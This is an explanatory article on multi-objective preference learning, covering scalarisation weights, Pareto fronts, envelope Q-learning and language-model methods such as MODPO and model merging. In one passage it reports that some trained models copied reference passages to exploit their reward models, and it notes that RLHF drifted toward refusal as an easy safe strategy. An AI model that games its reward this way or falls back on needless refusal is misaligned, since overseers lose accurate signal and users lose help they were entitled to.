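# Multi-objective preference learning from human feedback using scalarisation weights

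## Objectives, weights and comparisons

Multi-objective preference learning is a branch of machine learning that uses people's judgements to decide how to trade off conflicting goals. For example, a delivery robot that hurries takes more risks, and a chatbot that answers every request as fully as it can will sometimes provide something harmful. The methods keep a separate score for each goal, combine the scores using numerical weights, and train an agent to do well on the combined score, often for many different sets of weights at once. Few people can state their own weights as numbers, so researchers ask them which of two behaviours is better and infer the weights from their answers.

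The field combines two lines of research based on reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The first is multi-objective reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) sets out its basic concepts systematically. The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fit chatbots to human judgements.

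### Scoring a policy on several objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a single number as its reward. With several objectives the reward becomes a vector, with one component for each. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and its value is the vector of rewards that it collects on average:

V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward vector at step t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The same scheme applies to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that many RLHF methods treat the prompt as the situation and the whole response as a single action, so V is a list of scores for responses.

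Vectors have no natural order. If one policy is faster and another safer, nothing in the two vectors settles which is better. Linear scalarisation settles it with a weight vector w, a list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and say how much each objective counts:

w · V(π) = w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) + …

Many papers call w a "preference vector", which is easy to confuse with the judgements that people give. Much of the method's appeal is that the weighted sum of the totals equals the total of the weighted sums, so an engineer can apply the weights to every reward as it arrives and pass the result to any algorithm designed for a single reward. Sometimes the weights have a literal meaning, as in an example from Roijers and colleagues where a mine produces several minerals and the weights are their market prices.

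### Five policies for one robot

A delivery robot, for example, might choose among five policies, each scored on speed and safety, with higher scores being better. The weight on speed is w, and the weight on safety is 1 − w.

| Policy | (speed, safety) | Score at w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| B | (0, 10) | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| C | (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
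| D | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | (8.5, 1.5) | 3.6 | 5 | 5.7 | 6.4 |

A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w), and C scores 6 whatever the weights. So A is best when w is above 0.6, B when it is below 0.4, and C in between.

D never scores highest, because C is better on both objectives. In general, policy π′ Pareto-dominates π if Vᵢ(π′) ≥ Vᵢ(π) for every objective i, with strict inequality for at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no policy dominates, where any gain on one objective requires a loss on another. Here it consists of the outcomes of A, B, C and E. A convex coverage set can be smaller, because for each w it needs only one policy π that maximises w · V(π). Here A, B and C are enough.

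No policy dominates E, because A is faster but less safe and C is safer but slower. E's weighted score is 1.5 + 7w, which exceeds A's only when w is below 0.5 and C's only when w is above about 0.64. These conditions cannot both hold, so E does not score highest under any weight. It comes closest at w = 0.6, where it scores 5.7 and A and C both score 6. E is therefore a near-optimal policy, one whose weighted score is close to the best attainable under some weight vector. D is a suboptimal policy because it falls at least 2 points short of the best score under every weight.

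All these thresholds depend on the units, so a weight of 0.7 on speed has no meaning until one knows how the designer measured speed and safety. If the engineer had scored safety out of 100, C would be at (6, 60), and A would overtake it only at a weight of about 0.94. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lists this sensitivity to scale among the weaknesses of linear scalarisation.

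### What a weighted sum cannot select

E fails for a geometric reason. Suppose the robot tosses a biased coin before each trip, and follows A with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3. Over many trips it averages 0.7 × (10, 0) + 0.3 × (6, 6) = (8.8, 1.8), which beats E by 0.3 on each objective. The mixture's weighted score is the same 0.7/0.3 average of A's and C's weighted scores, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. Whatever the weights, E scores less than the mixture, and therefore less than the better of A and C.

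Conversely, if no mixture of policies beats a given policy on every objective, that policy is optimal for some weight vector, perhaps tied with others. Linear scalarisation therefore misses exactly those policies that some mixture beats on every objective.

Whether weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy depends on whether the agent may randomise. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved that when it may, the attainable average values form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. Weighted sums with every weight above zero then find all the Pareto-optimal policies and only those. This guarantee fails for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation, and some Pareto-optimal policies are not best under any weights.

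The corners of the polytope are deterministic policies. According to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), any point on the front can be reached by mixing some of these policies, and the mixture never needs more policies than there are objectives. The robot has two objectives, so two policies are enough, provided they are neighbouring corners. A and B are not neighbours, and an even mixture of them averages (5, 5), which is worse than C on both objectives.

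Even with randomisation, weights give only coarse control. Every mixture of A and C scores 6 at w = 0.6, so no weight singles out the point (8.8, 1.8). Training should produce A if w is slightly higher and C if it is slightly lower. Qiu and colleagues object to linear scalarisation for this reason and prefer Tchebycheff scalarisation, a non-linear rule that can single out such points.

There are also cases where a coin toss is not an acceptable substitute for E. Roijers and colleagues point out that choosing a patient's treatment by coin toss may be unethical. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dam controller with some chance of opening the gates and draining the reservoir, which would be unacceptable even if its average performance were good.

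The average may be the wrong thing to measure, because no single trip under the mixture has the outcome (8.8, 1.8). Each trip is either (10, 0) or (6, 6), and neither suits a customer who needs one delivery that is fast and not wholly reckless. Hayes and colleagues distinguish the utility of average returns from the average utility of single returns. The two lead to the same policies when utility is a weighted sum, but can lead to very different ones otherwise.

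Restricting the policy class can bring the problem back. A training method searches only the policies its network can represent, and these may not include the mixture, even though anyone who stores A and C separately could build it by flipping a coin to choose between them.

Deterministic policies can partly get around this limitation by alternating between actions. Roijers and colleagues describe a task with one state and three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Neither always taking the first action nor always taking the second dominates always taking the third. But a policy that alternates between the first two does better than the third on both objectives when the discount factor γ exceeds 0.5. This policy has to depend on the time step as well as the state.

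### Measuring a set of policies

A method that trains for many weights produces a set of policies, and researchers want a number with which to compare one set with another. Many use hypervolume. Fix a reference point v_ref that is no better than any policy on any objective, draw a box from it to the value of each policy in the set S, and measure the region that the boxes cover together:

HV(S) = volume of the union of the boxes [v_ref, V(π)], for all π in S

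With the reference point at (−1, −1), A, B and C together cover an area of 57. Adding D doesn't change this, because its box lies inside C's. Adding E raises the area to 60.75. If the reference point moves to (0, 0), the boxes of A and B have no area, so all three points together cover an area of 36, the same as C alone.

Expected utility instead measures how well the set serves a person whose weights come from a random draw. For weighted sums, *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives it as

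EU(S) = E_w[ max over π in S of w · V(π) ]

If w is uniform between 0 and 1, the set of A, B and C has an expected utility of 7.6, and adding D or E doesn't change it. Dropping C lowers it only to 7.5, although a person with equal weights loses a full point. Hayes and colleagues describe a companion measure, maximal utility loss, for that worst case. If w is instead uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, dropping C lowers expected utility by half a point, so the metric depends on the assumed distribution of weights. The Dirichlet distribution is a convenient choice, with parameters that control whether the sampled weight vectors fall near the centre, near the edges or evenly.

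Finding E raises hypervolume but not expected utility, and Hayes and colleagues prefer expected utility. They argue that when utility is known to be linear, hypervolume rewards policies in the dents of the front that improve nobody's utility. The argument is sound under that assumption. But if some users care about single outcomes, or have tastes that no weighted sum captures, E may be exactly what they want, and finding it won't raise an expected utility computed from weighted sums.

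### From weights to comparisons

Hardly anyone can say that speed matters 0.7 to them, but most people can say which of two trips they preferred. Such a judgement is a comparison, and a collection of them is a comparison dataset (often called a preference dataset). The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the chance of preferring one option rises with its score advantage along a logistic curve:

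P(π preferred to π′) = σ( w · V(π) − w · V(π′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A person with w = 0.7 scores A at 7 and C at 6, so the probability that they prefer A is σ(7 − 6), about 0.73. A person with w = 0.5 scores A at 5 and C at 6, so the probability falls to σ(5 − 6), about 0.27. The same formula applies to two single trips or two chatbot responses, with their own scores in place of the averages.

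Learning from comparisons runs the formula in reverse. The scores are now unknown, and a reward model r, usually a neural network, has to supply them. Record y = 1 if the person preferred the first option and y = 0 if the second, let p = σ(r(first) − r(second)), and adjust r to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

L = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

If the model gives A a chance of 0.73 and the person picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the person picks C, the loss is 1.31 and the correction to the model is larger. Minimising the average loss over the dataset means finding the scores that make the recorded answers most probable.

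The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves each probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the scores' absolute level, as Liu and colleagues note. They also describe a common extension that multiplies the difference by β, a number representing how closely a person's choices follow the scores. With β = 3, the person with w = 0.7 would choose A over C about 95 per cent of the time. Hesitation can therefore mean that the options are nearly equal in value or that the person is inconsistent.

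### Two jobs for the weights

Weights have two roles in this research, and the shared notation can obscure the difference. During training, the designer uses them to vary the policy's behaviour. Abdolmaleki and colleagues draw a weight vector from a chosen distribution, give it to the policy as an extra input, and keep it fixed for a whole episode (one run of the task from start to finish). This produces a weight-conditioned policy, a single policy whose behaviour changes with the weights it receives. A sampled weight such as w = 0.2 need not reflect any person's preferences, as long as the sampled weights lead to a useful range of behaviour.

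Sampling weights evenly does not guarantee such a range. Hayes and colleagues trained a simulated dam controller 30 times, with weights on flooding and water supply drawn uniformly, and the great majority of runs ended near the same outcome. The robot example shows how this can happen. Every w between 0.6 and 1 leads to A, so 40 per cent of uniform samples would be spent relearning the same policy.

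When a person compares two behaviours, the weights are a hypothesis about how much that person values each objective. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) assume that each user has a hidden weight vector and prefers the policy with the higher weighted value, unless the gap is too small to notice.

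The hypothesis can be false. In one of their examples, a drive to the airport takes 40 minutes nine times in ten and three hours otherwise, while the subway always takes an hour. The drive averages 54 minutes, so a user who weighs only average time should drive, but a traveller with a flight to catch may sensibly take the subway. Adding reliability as another objective can fix the model, but the designer has to think of it.

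Shao and colleagues imagine one policy that produces good and bad trips at random and another that produces only mediocre ones. Comparing one trip from each cannot show which policy a person prefers, so they propose showing the person small sets of trips with their probabilities.

Many experiments replace the person with a scripted teacher, a program that answers comparisons using a known reward function. The programmer sets the hidden weights in that function, so such an experiment can show that a method recovers weights but not that people have them.

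In the standard set-up, as described in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), weight vectors both represent the possible users and define the goal of training, which is a set of policies that includes the best one for each vector. Finding the vector that matches a given user is a separate problem. Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, observe that this problem has received far less attention than training methods, because researchers usually assume that someone will supply the weights.

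Standard RLHF omits the weights and fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons. Such a model has no input for w, so it cannot represent a disagreement between people who weigh the objectives differently. Suppose half the judges have w = 0.7 and half have w = 0.5, and their probabilities of preferring A to C are 0.73 and 0.27 respectively. These average to 0.5, so the best-fitting model gives A and C the same score and treats the disagreement about speed and safety as noise, even though none of the judges is indifferent between A and C.

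Pooling can also put the options in the wrong order. Suppose 55 per cent of judges have w = 0.9 and the rest have w = 0.1. C is worth 6 to everyone, while A is worth 9 to the majority and 1 to the minority, an average of 5.4. Yet A wins about 53 per cent of its comparisons with C, so a model fitted to them ranks A higher. This happens because the logistic curve flattens at its ends, so a minority judge's 5-point preference for C affects the data only slightly more than a majority judge's 3-point preference for A. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) identifies a general fault in standard fitting, which is biased and fails to recover people's average utility when they differ systematically.

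Even a correct average would assign C to everybody, which is worth 6 to each group, although A is worth 9 to one group and B is worth 9 to the other. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes the same point about chatbots. If 60 per cent of judges like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful caveats, a model trained on the pooled data becomes direct with everyone. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, see a similar danger in using any single utility function to represent a whole population. They suggest learning a range of policies and choosing among them when the system is in use.

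Alternatively, the reward model can use a separate reward for each type of person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) keeps the Bradley–Terry curve but gives each type i the reward rᵢ = φ · θᵢ, where φ describes the response and θᵢ is specific to that type. If φ is the vector of objective scores and θᵢ is the type's weights, this is the robot's formula with a different w for each type.

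## Envelope Q-learning: one policy network trained across random weights

*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) introduced envelope Q-learning, which trains a single policy to act well under whatever weights it is given as input. Some later methods that learn rewards from comparisons still use it to train the policy, including the one in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025).

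Ordinary Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward an agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each action, the algorithm moves this estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′.

In envelope Q-learning, the Q-function also takes a weight vector w as an input. A neural network computes its output Q(s, a, w), a vector with one estimate for each objective. For a robot with four actions and two objectives, the network has eight outputs. The policy takes the action with the highest weighted score, w · Q(s, a, w).

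### One training step

At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a random weight vector w. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest weighted score or, with probability ε, a random action to keep exploring. It then stores the state, the action, the reward vector and the next state in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience.

To update the network, the algorithm draws a batch of these stored transitions and a fresh set W of weight vectors, and pairs every transition with every weight vector. A batch of 32 transitions and 32 weight vectors gives 1,024 training examples. The pairing is valid because the weights affect which action the agent chooses but not what happens after that action. A trip the robot made under weights that favour speed still shows how safe the route was, so it can also train the network for weights that favour safety. Yang and colleagues adapted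 this reuse from hindsight experience replay, which uses one episode to train for several goals.

Each pair gets a target:

y = r + γ Q(s′, a\*, w\*), where a\* and w\* maximise w · Q(s′, a′, w′) over all actions a′ and all w′ in W

The original w does all the scoring, and the alternative weights w′ only add candidates. With an average over possible next states, and a search over every possible weight vector instead of a sample, this becomes the operator T that gives the method its theory:

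(TQ)(s, a, w) = r(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a\*, w\*) ]

The best candidates for all the different w form the convex envelope of the solutions found so far, hence the algorithm's name.

### Sharing solutions between weights

Suppose the delivery robot has learned the wrong behaviour for each of two weights. From s′, its network predicts an outcome of (0, 10) when the weight on speed is 0.7, and (10, 0) when it is 0.3. Each outcome scores 3 under the weight it was predicted for and would score 7 under the other. The envelope update for 0.7 scores both predictions with that weight and builds its target from the higher-scoring one, (10, 0).

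A scalarised update, the main alternative, compares only the predictions made for the weight 0.7, so it cannot use (10, 0). It can still learn the fast route eventually by replaying the same stored trips, but it has to work out the route's value again for this weight, one step at a time. A diagram in the paper shows the same problem. The agent has found two optimal solutions, each under the weights that suit the other. A scalarised update for the first weights then leads to a worse third solution, even though the agent has already seen a better one.

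This extra search helps only during training. Once Q is optimal, no prediction for another w′ scores higher under w than the prediction for w.

### Why the loss has two parts

The network learns by minimising a mixture of two losses:

L_A = E[ ‖y − Q(s, a, w)‖² ]

L_B = E[ | w · y − w · Q(s, a, w) | ]

L = (1 − λ) L_A + λ L_B

L_A trains the network to match the target on every objective. This is hard because the optimal solutions are separate points, and the target jumps from one to another as the weights change. For the delivery robot, the best outcome jumps from (6, 6) to (10, 0) as the weight on speed passes 0.6. According to Yang and colleagues, this gives the loss many local minima where training can get stuck.

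L_B compares only weighted scores, which do not jump at a weight of 0.6 because both outcomes score 6 there. But L_B alone cannot distinguish between predictions with the same weighted score. At equal weights, for example, (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) all score 5. Training therefore starts with λ = 0, which pulls the predictions towards outcomes the agent can obtain, and gradually raises λ to 1 to concentrate on the weighted score.

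### What the theory guarantees

Yang and colleagues measure the distance between two Q-functions as the largest difference in their weighted scores over all states, actions and weights:

d(Q, Q′) = sup | w · Q(s, a, w) − w · Q′(s, a, w) |

They prove that T leaves the optimal Q-function unchanged and that d(TQ, TQ′) ≤ γ d(Q, Q′). With γ = 0.9, each application of T removes at least a tenth of the remaining error, so repeated applications shrink it toward zero. Only the weighted scores have to converge, so where two solutions tie, as A and C do at 0.6, the algorithm may settle on either.

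The proof covers the tabular case, in which the algorithm keeps a separate estimate for every state and action and applies T exactly. Zhou, Chen and Gu (2020), in *Provable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Generative Models*, point out that this requires knowing the probability of every transition, which their own version estimates from a simulator. The number of samples it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of objectives and does not depend on the number of weight vectors, whereas collecting new data for each weight vector would multiply the number of samples. This advantage comes from reusing the data, so solving the same estimated model separately for each weight vector would take more computation but no more samples.

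Neither result guarantees that a neural network will converge. If every round of training produces a Q-function within ε of TQ, the final error is at most ε/(1 − γ). But this bound is 100ε when γ = 0.99, and ε isn't guaranteed to be small. Even perfect training would cover only the convex part of the front, so the delivery robot would learn A, B and C but not E.

### The 2019 experiments

Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm on four simulated tasks. Their main baseline was a scalarised algorithm that also used one weight-conditioned network and replayed old transitions under new weights. In two of the tasks they knew every optimal solution and could calculate a coverage ratio. This is the harmonic mean of the share of the agent's solutions that were optimal and the share of all optimal solutions that the agent found. A perfect result is 1.

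In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine trades time against the value of ten treasures. The original game was designed to show the limits of linear scalarisation, but Yang and colleagues used a version with a convex Pareto front. Both algorithms nearly solved it, with coverage of 0.994 for the envelope method and 0.989 for the baseline.

Fruit Tree Navigation was harder. The agent descends a binary tree to one of 64 fruits, or one of 128 in a deeper tree. Each fruit has its own amounts of six nutrients and is optimal under some weights. The table gives average coverage over five runs of 5,000 training episodes each.

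| Weight vectors per update | 64 fruits: envelope | 64 fruits: scalarised | 128 fruits: envelope | 128 fruits: scalarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.924 | 0.625 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| 4 | 0.986 | 0.765 | 0.654 | 0.697 |
| 32 | 0.987 | 0.914 | 0.800 | 0.683 |
| 128 | 0.995 | 0.926 | 0.820 | 0.672 |

The envelope method is ahead in every row except one, where the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. But in the first row, W contains only one weight vector, so the published algorithm has no alternatives to search, and sharing between weights cannot explain the gap of 0.3 on the smaller tree. The gap more likely arises because the envelope network predicts all six nutrients for each action, while the baseline's network predicts only a weighted score. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the envelope itself.

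The third task was a restaurant-booking dialogue with a simulated user, where the objectives were success and brevity. After 3,000 training dialogues, Yang and colleagues tested each policy on 5,000 more with random weights. The envelope policy succeeded in 89.5 per cent of dialogues and averaged a weighted score of 2.65, against 86.4 per cent and 2.38 for the scalarised baseline. They also trained three ordinary policies with fixed weights. The best of these, with a weight of 0.8 on brevity, scored 2.53. This is close to the envelope policy's score, given the reported spread of 0.22 on each figure. The fixed policies did well mainly for users whose weights were close to those used in training.

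The researchers also built the envelope update into an actor-critic method, which trains a separate network to choose actions, and tested it on the video game *Super Mario Bros.* with five objectives. Its weighted score averaged 321 over random weights, about twice the baseline's 163. The advantage depended heavily on the weights. With half the weight on coins and half on defeating enemies, the envelope method scored 233 and the baseline 77, but with equal weights on all five objectives they scored 320 and 302.

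### Inferring hidden weights from rewards

After training, a user who knows their weights can enter them. Yang and colleagues also considered a new task where the weights are hidden and the reward is a single number. In this adaptation phase, the policy network stays fixed and the algorithm searches for the weights that produce the highest reward. It draws weight vectors from a bell-shaped distribution, runs the policy with them, and shifts the centre of the distribution towards those that produced higher rewards.

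On the fruit tree, 15 episodes were enough to infer weights close to the true ones. When only protein counted, the algorithm put a weight of 0.96 on protein, and when only vitamins counted, it put 0.75 on vitamins. The Mario results were weaker. Five versions of the game each rewarded a single objective, and after 100 episodes the algorithm had put the largest weight on the correct objective in three of them, compared with none for the scalarised baseline. One of the two failures was the version that rewarded defeating enemies, where the algorithm put 0.39 on coins and 0.23 on enemies.

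Yang and colleagues note that different weights can produce the same behaviour, which is part of the difficulty. For the delivery robot, speed weights of 0.7 and 0.9 both lead to A, so we can't tell them apart from its rewards. The search can therefore find a suitable policy without finding the true weights. The search also needs a numerical score after every episode, which comparisons do not provide.

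### One network or many

The alternative is to train a separate policy for each weight vector in a grid, but the number of runs grows quickly with the number of objectives. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) used steps of 0.1, which took 11 runs for two objectives and 64 for three. The same step size would require about 3,000 runs for the fruit tree's six nutrients.

Many of those runs would also be redundant. In a navigation task with three objectives, Shah and Jeewa's 64 runs of 800,000 steps each produced only about a dozen distinct solutions with linear weights. In a version of Deep Sea Treasure with a non-convex Pareto front, their 11 runs ended with only the two extremes of the ten Pareto-optimal solutions. Envelope Q-learning would avoid the repeated training, but it would still miss the other eight solutions because it relies on the same weighted sums.

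*Momba* (2026) observes that the best behaviour can differ so much between weights that a single policy struggles to generalise across them. Separate policies avoid this conflict and can still share experience. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each policy its own weights but trains them all from a common replay buffer.

The 2019 algorithm is also limited to a finite list of actions. *Q-Pensieve* (2022) tested it on a simulated hopping robot with three continuous controls by dividing each control into five settings, which gives 125 combinations. The newer method in that paper beat the 2019 algorithm by a wide margin.

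Researchers still use envelope Q-learning, for example to manage autonomous networks in *From Intents to Actions* (2026), but it is no longer among the strongest weight-conditioned methods. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with three other methods on 16 simulated resource-allocation problems, and it achieved the largest hypervolume on only one. Some of the problems have non-convex fronts, which put weighted sums at a disadvantage. But even on the simplest problem, whose front is smooth and convex, it reached 89 per cent of the attainable hypervolume, while the other three reached at least 97 per cent.

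## Language models for many weights: separate, merged and conditioned models

Chatbot developers face a trade-off similar to the delivery robot's. If someone asks how to pick a lock, a model can explain in detail, which is more helpful, or refuse, which is less likely to do harm. Some datasets record judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For BeaverTails, for example, people compared pairs of responses to provocative prompts and judged which response was more helpful and which was more harmless. Developers can train a separate reward model on each set of comparisons.

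### One training run per weight vector

Multi-objective RLHF is the most direct approach. The developer picks a weight vector w and fine-tunes a language model π to maximise

E[ w · r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response from π, and r(x, y) is the vector of reward-model scores. The reference model π_ref is the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over π's responses, so it starts at zero and grows as π moves away from π_ref. This penalty discourages text that reads badly but scores well because of errors in the reward models. Its strength, β, is unrelated to the earlier β, which described how consistently a person chooses.

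With separate models, every new weight vector w requires another training run and another copy of the model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, measured 13.8 GPU hours to train one model with 7 billion parameters on BeaverTails. At that rate, training models for two objectives with weights in steps of 0.1 would take about 150 GPU hours for the eleven weight vectors. The number of vectors grows quickly with more objectives, as it did for control tasks.

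### MODPO: a weighted goal from one objective's comparisons

Zhou and colleagues kept this goal but removed the reinforcement learning. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the exact solution to the problem above:

π_w(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( w · r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

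Each response starts with its probability under π_ref and gains or loses according to its weighted score. Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

w · r(x, y) = β log( π_w(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

We cannot compute Z(x) because there are too many possible responses. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's score from another's for the same prompt.

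Next, pick an objective k that has a comparison dataset. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ on this objective with probability σ(r_k(x, y₁) − r_k(x, y₂)). The full weighted score is w_k r_k plus the contribution of all the other objectives, which we can write as w_−k · r_−k. Solving for r_k and subtracting gives

r_k(x, y₁) − r_k(x, y₂) = (1/w_k) [ β (ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂)) − m ]

Here ℓ(y) = log(π_w(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) is how much training has changed the log-probability of response y. The margin, m = w_−k · (r_−k(x, y₁) − r_−k(x, y₂)), is y₁'s weighted advantage over y₂ on the other objectives, as scored by their reward models.

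The last step replaces π_w with the model in training and applies the usual cross-entropy loss. If y⁺ is the response the judge preferred on objective k and y⁻ is the other, the loss is

L = −log σ( (1/w_k) [ β (ℓ(y⁺) − ℓ(y⁻)) − m ] )

When w_k = 1, the margin is zero and this is the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose the two responses are a detailed answer and a refusal, and the comparisons concern helpfulness. About 73 per cent of judges find the detailed answer more helpful, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. The harmlessness reward model scores the detailed answer 2 points below the refusal. Let both weights be 0.5 and β = 0.5.

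Before training, both values of ℓ are zero. With the detailed answer as y₁, the margin is 0.5 × (−2) = −1, and the formula gives a helpfulness gap of (1/0.5)(0 + 1) = 2. A gap of 2 implies that 88 per cent of judges should find the detailed answer more helpful. The figure is so high because leaving the probabilities unchanged is correct only if the two responses have equal weighted scores, which would require a helpfulness gap of 2 to offset the harm.

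The judges' answers support a gap of only 1, so training makes the detailed answer less likely relative to the refusal. It stops when ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂) = −1, where the formula gives (1/0.5)(−0.5 + 1) = 1. The average loss has then fallen from 0.66 to 0.58. Other weights lead to different results from the same comparisons:

| Weight on helpfulness | Weighted advantage of the detailed answer | Final ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂) | Odds of detailed answer against refusal, relative to the start |
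|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | × 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | × 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | × 7.4 |

With equal weights, a dataset in which most judges preferred the detailed answer trains the model towards refusing. The margin from the harmlessness reward model causes this, so errors in that reward model matter a great deal. The reward model must also give sensible scores to responses from the helpfulness dataset, which may differ from those it was trained on.

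The formula divides by w_k, so it fails at w_k = 0. In their main safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem with a language model trained with DPO on the harmlessness comparisons. They used it as both the harmlessness reward model and the policy for a helpfulness weight of zero.

### MODPO's results, then and later

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on a 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, using 10,000 BeaverTails examples and six weight vectors. In their first experiment, they used two existing reward models to relabel every comparison and later to score the trained models. MODPO's front was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF. MODPO was generally better on helpfulness, while RLHF was slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because refusing is a safe strategy that is easy to find with reinforcement learning.

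They then trained on the original human comparisons, with GPT-3.5 judging helpfulness and GPT-4 judging harmlessness. MODPO again had the better Pareto front, and each model took 4.0 GPU hours to train instead of 13.8. MODPO still needs a separate run for each weight vector, but the harmlessness reward model needs training only once.

In a second task, LLaMA-7B answered questions from reference passages. The researchers balanced people's overall judgements against relevance, factuality or completeness. MODPO did better than RLHF in all three pairings and used 9.4 GPU hours per model, compared with 34.0 for RLHF. However, the evaluation used the same reward models as the training, so it could not detect a model that exploited the reward models' errors. When the weight on overall judgements was low, some models copied passages from the reference text, which is an easy way to avoid factual mistakes.

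MODPO has had mixed results in later work. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, retrained it for each of five weight vectors. It produced a strong Pareto front on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, but did poorly on TL;DR, where models summarise Reddit posts. They suggest it did poorly there because the datasets behind the two summary objectives were too different.

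### Combining experts after training

A cheaper approach is to train one expert model per objective and combine the experts when a user supplies weights. Rewarded Soups, introduced in 2023, averages their parameters:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …

If a parameter is 0.2 in the helpfulness expert and 0.4 in the harmlessness expert, it is 0.26 in the merged model at w = (0.7, 0.3). The experts must share an architecture and a starting point. The method also assumes that moving in a straight line between their parameters produces useful intermediate behaviour. We can calculate the average outcome in advance when the robot tosses a coin between A and C, but no such calculation exists for a model with averaged parameters. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) point out in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that a rule produces the intermediate trade-offs and that training never optimises them.

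An expert trained only for helpfulness may also become very poor at harmlessness. Bone Soup avoids such extreme experts by training each expert on a skewed mixture of the objectives, for example with weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), and corrects for the skew when it merges the experts. Merging the two experts equally then corresponds to equal weights. If the correction is linear, the weights (0.9, 0.1) require 1.5 times the first expert minus 0.5 times the second, since 1.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.9. The merged model can therefore lie outside the range between the two experts, but this relies even more heavily on the parameters behaving linearly.

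Multi-Objective Decoding leaves the parameters alone and combines the experts' predictions for the next token, the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, give the formula behind it. If each expert πᵢ is the exact optimum for its own objective, with the same π_ref and β, then

π_w(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w₁ · π₂(y|x)^w₂ · …

This follows from the solution MODPO starts with. Each expert is proportional to π_ref · exp(rᵢ/β), and because the weights sum to 1, the product is proportional to π_ref · exp(w · r/β).

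Suppose the helpfulness expert gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.2, while the harmlessness expert gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With equal weights, we multiply the square roots of each word's two probabilities and rescale, which gives 0.4 for "Sure" and 0.6 for "Sorry".

The formula is exact for whole responses. Applying it one token at a time is an approximation, because the rescaling at each step does not account for how the response could continue. The experts must share a vocabulary, and all of them must run for every token. Serving therefore takes more compute with each added objective, although a new weight vector needs no training.

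*Bone Soups* (2025) reports that its method significantly outperformed two older methods, Rewarded Soups and Multi-Objective Decoding, at balancing the faithfulness of Reddit summaries against people's judgements of them.

### Giving one model the weights

Like envelope Q-learning, some language-model methods train a single weight-conditioned policy. They differ mainly in how the weights enter the model. Panacea (2024) builds them into the network. It adds a small trainable update, made up of separate components, to each adapted layer and uses the weights to scale some of these components. During training, it draws weights from a fixed distribution that covers the whole range, with extra emphasis on the extremes. It assumes that adjusting these few scaling factors can change the model's behaviour enough.

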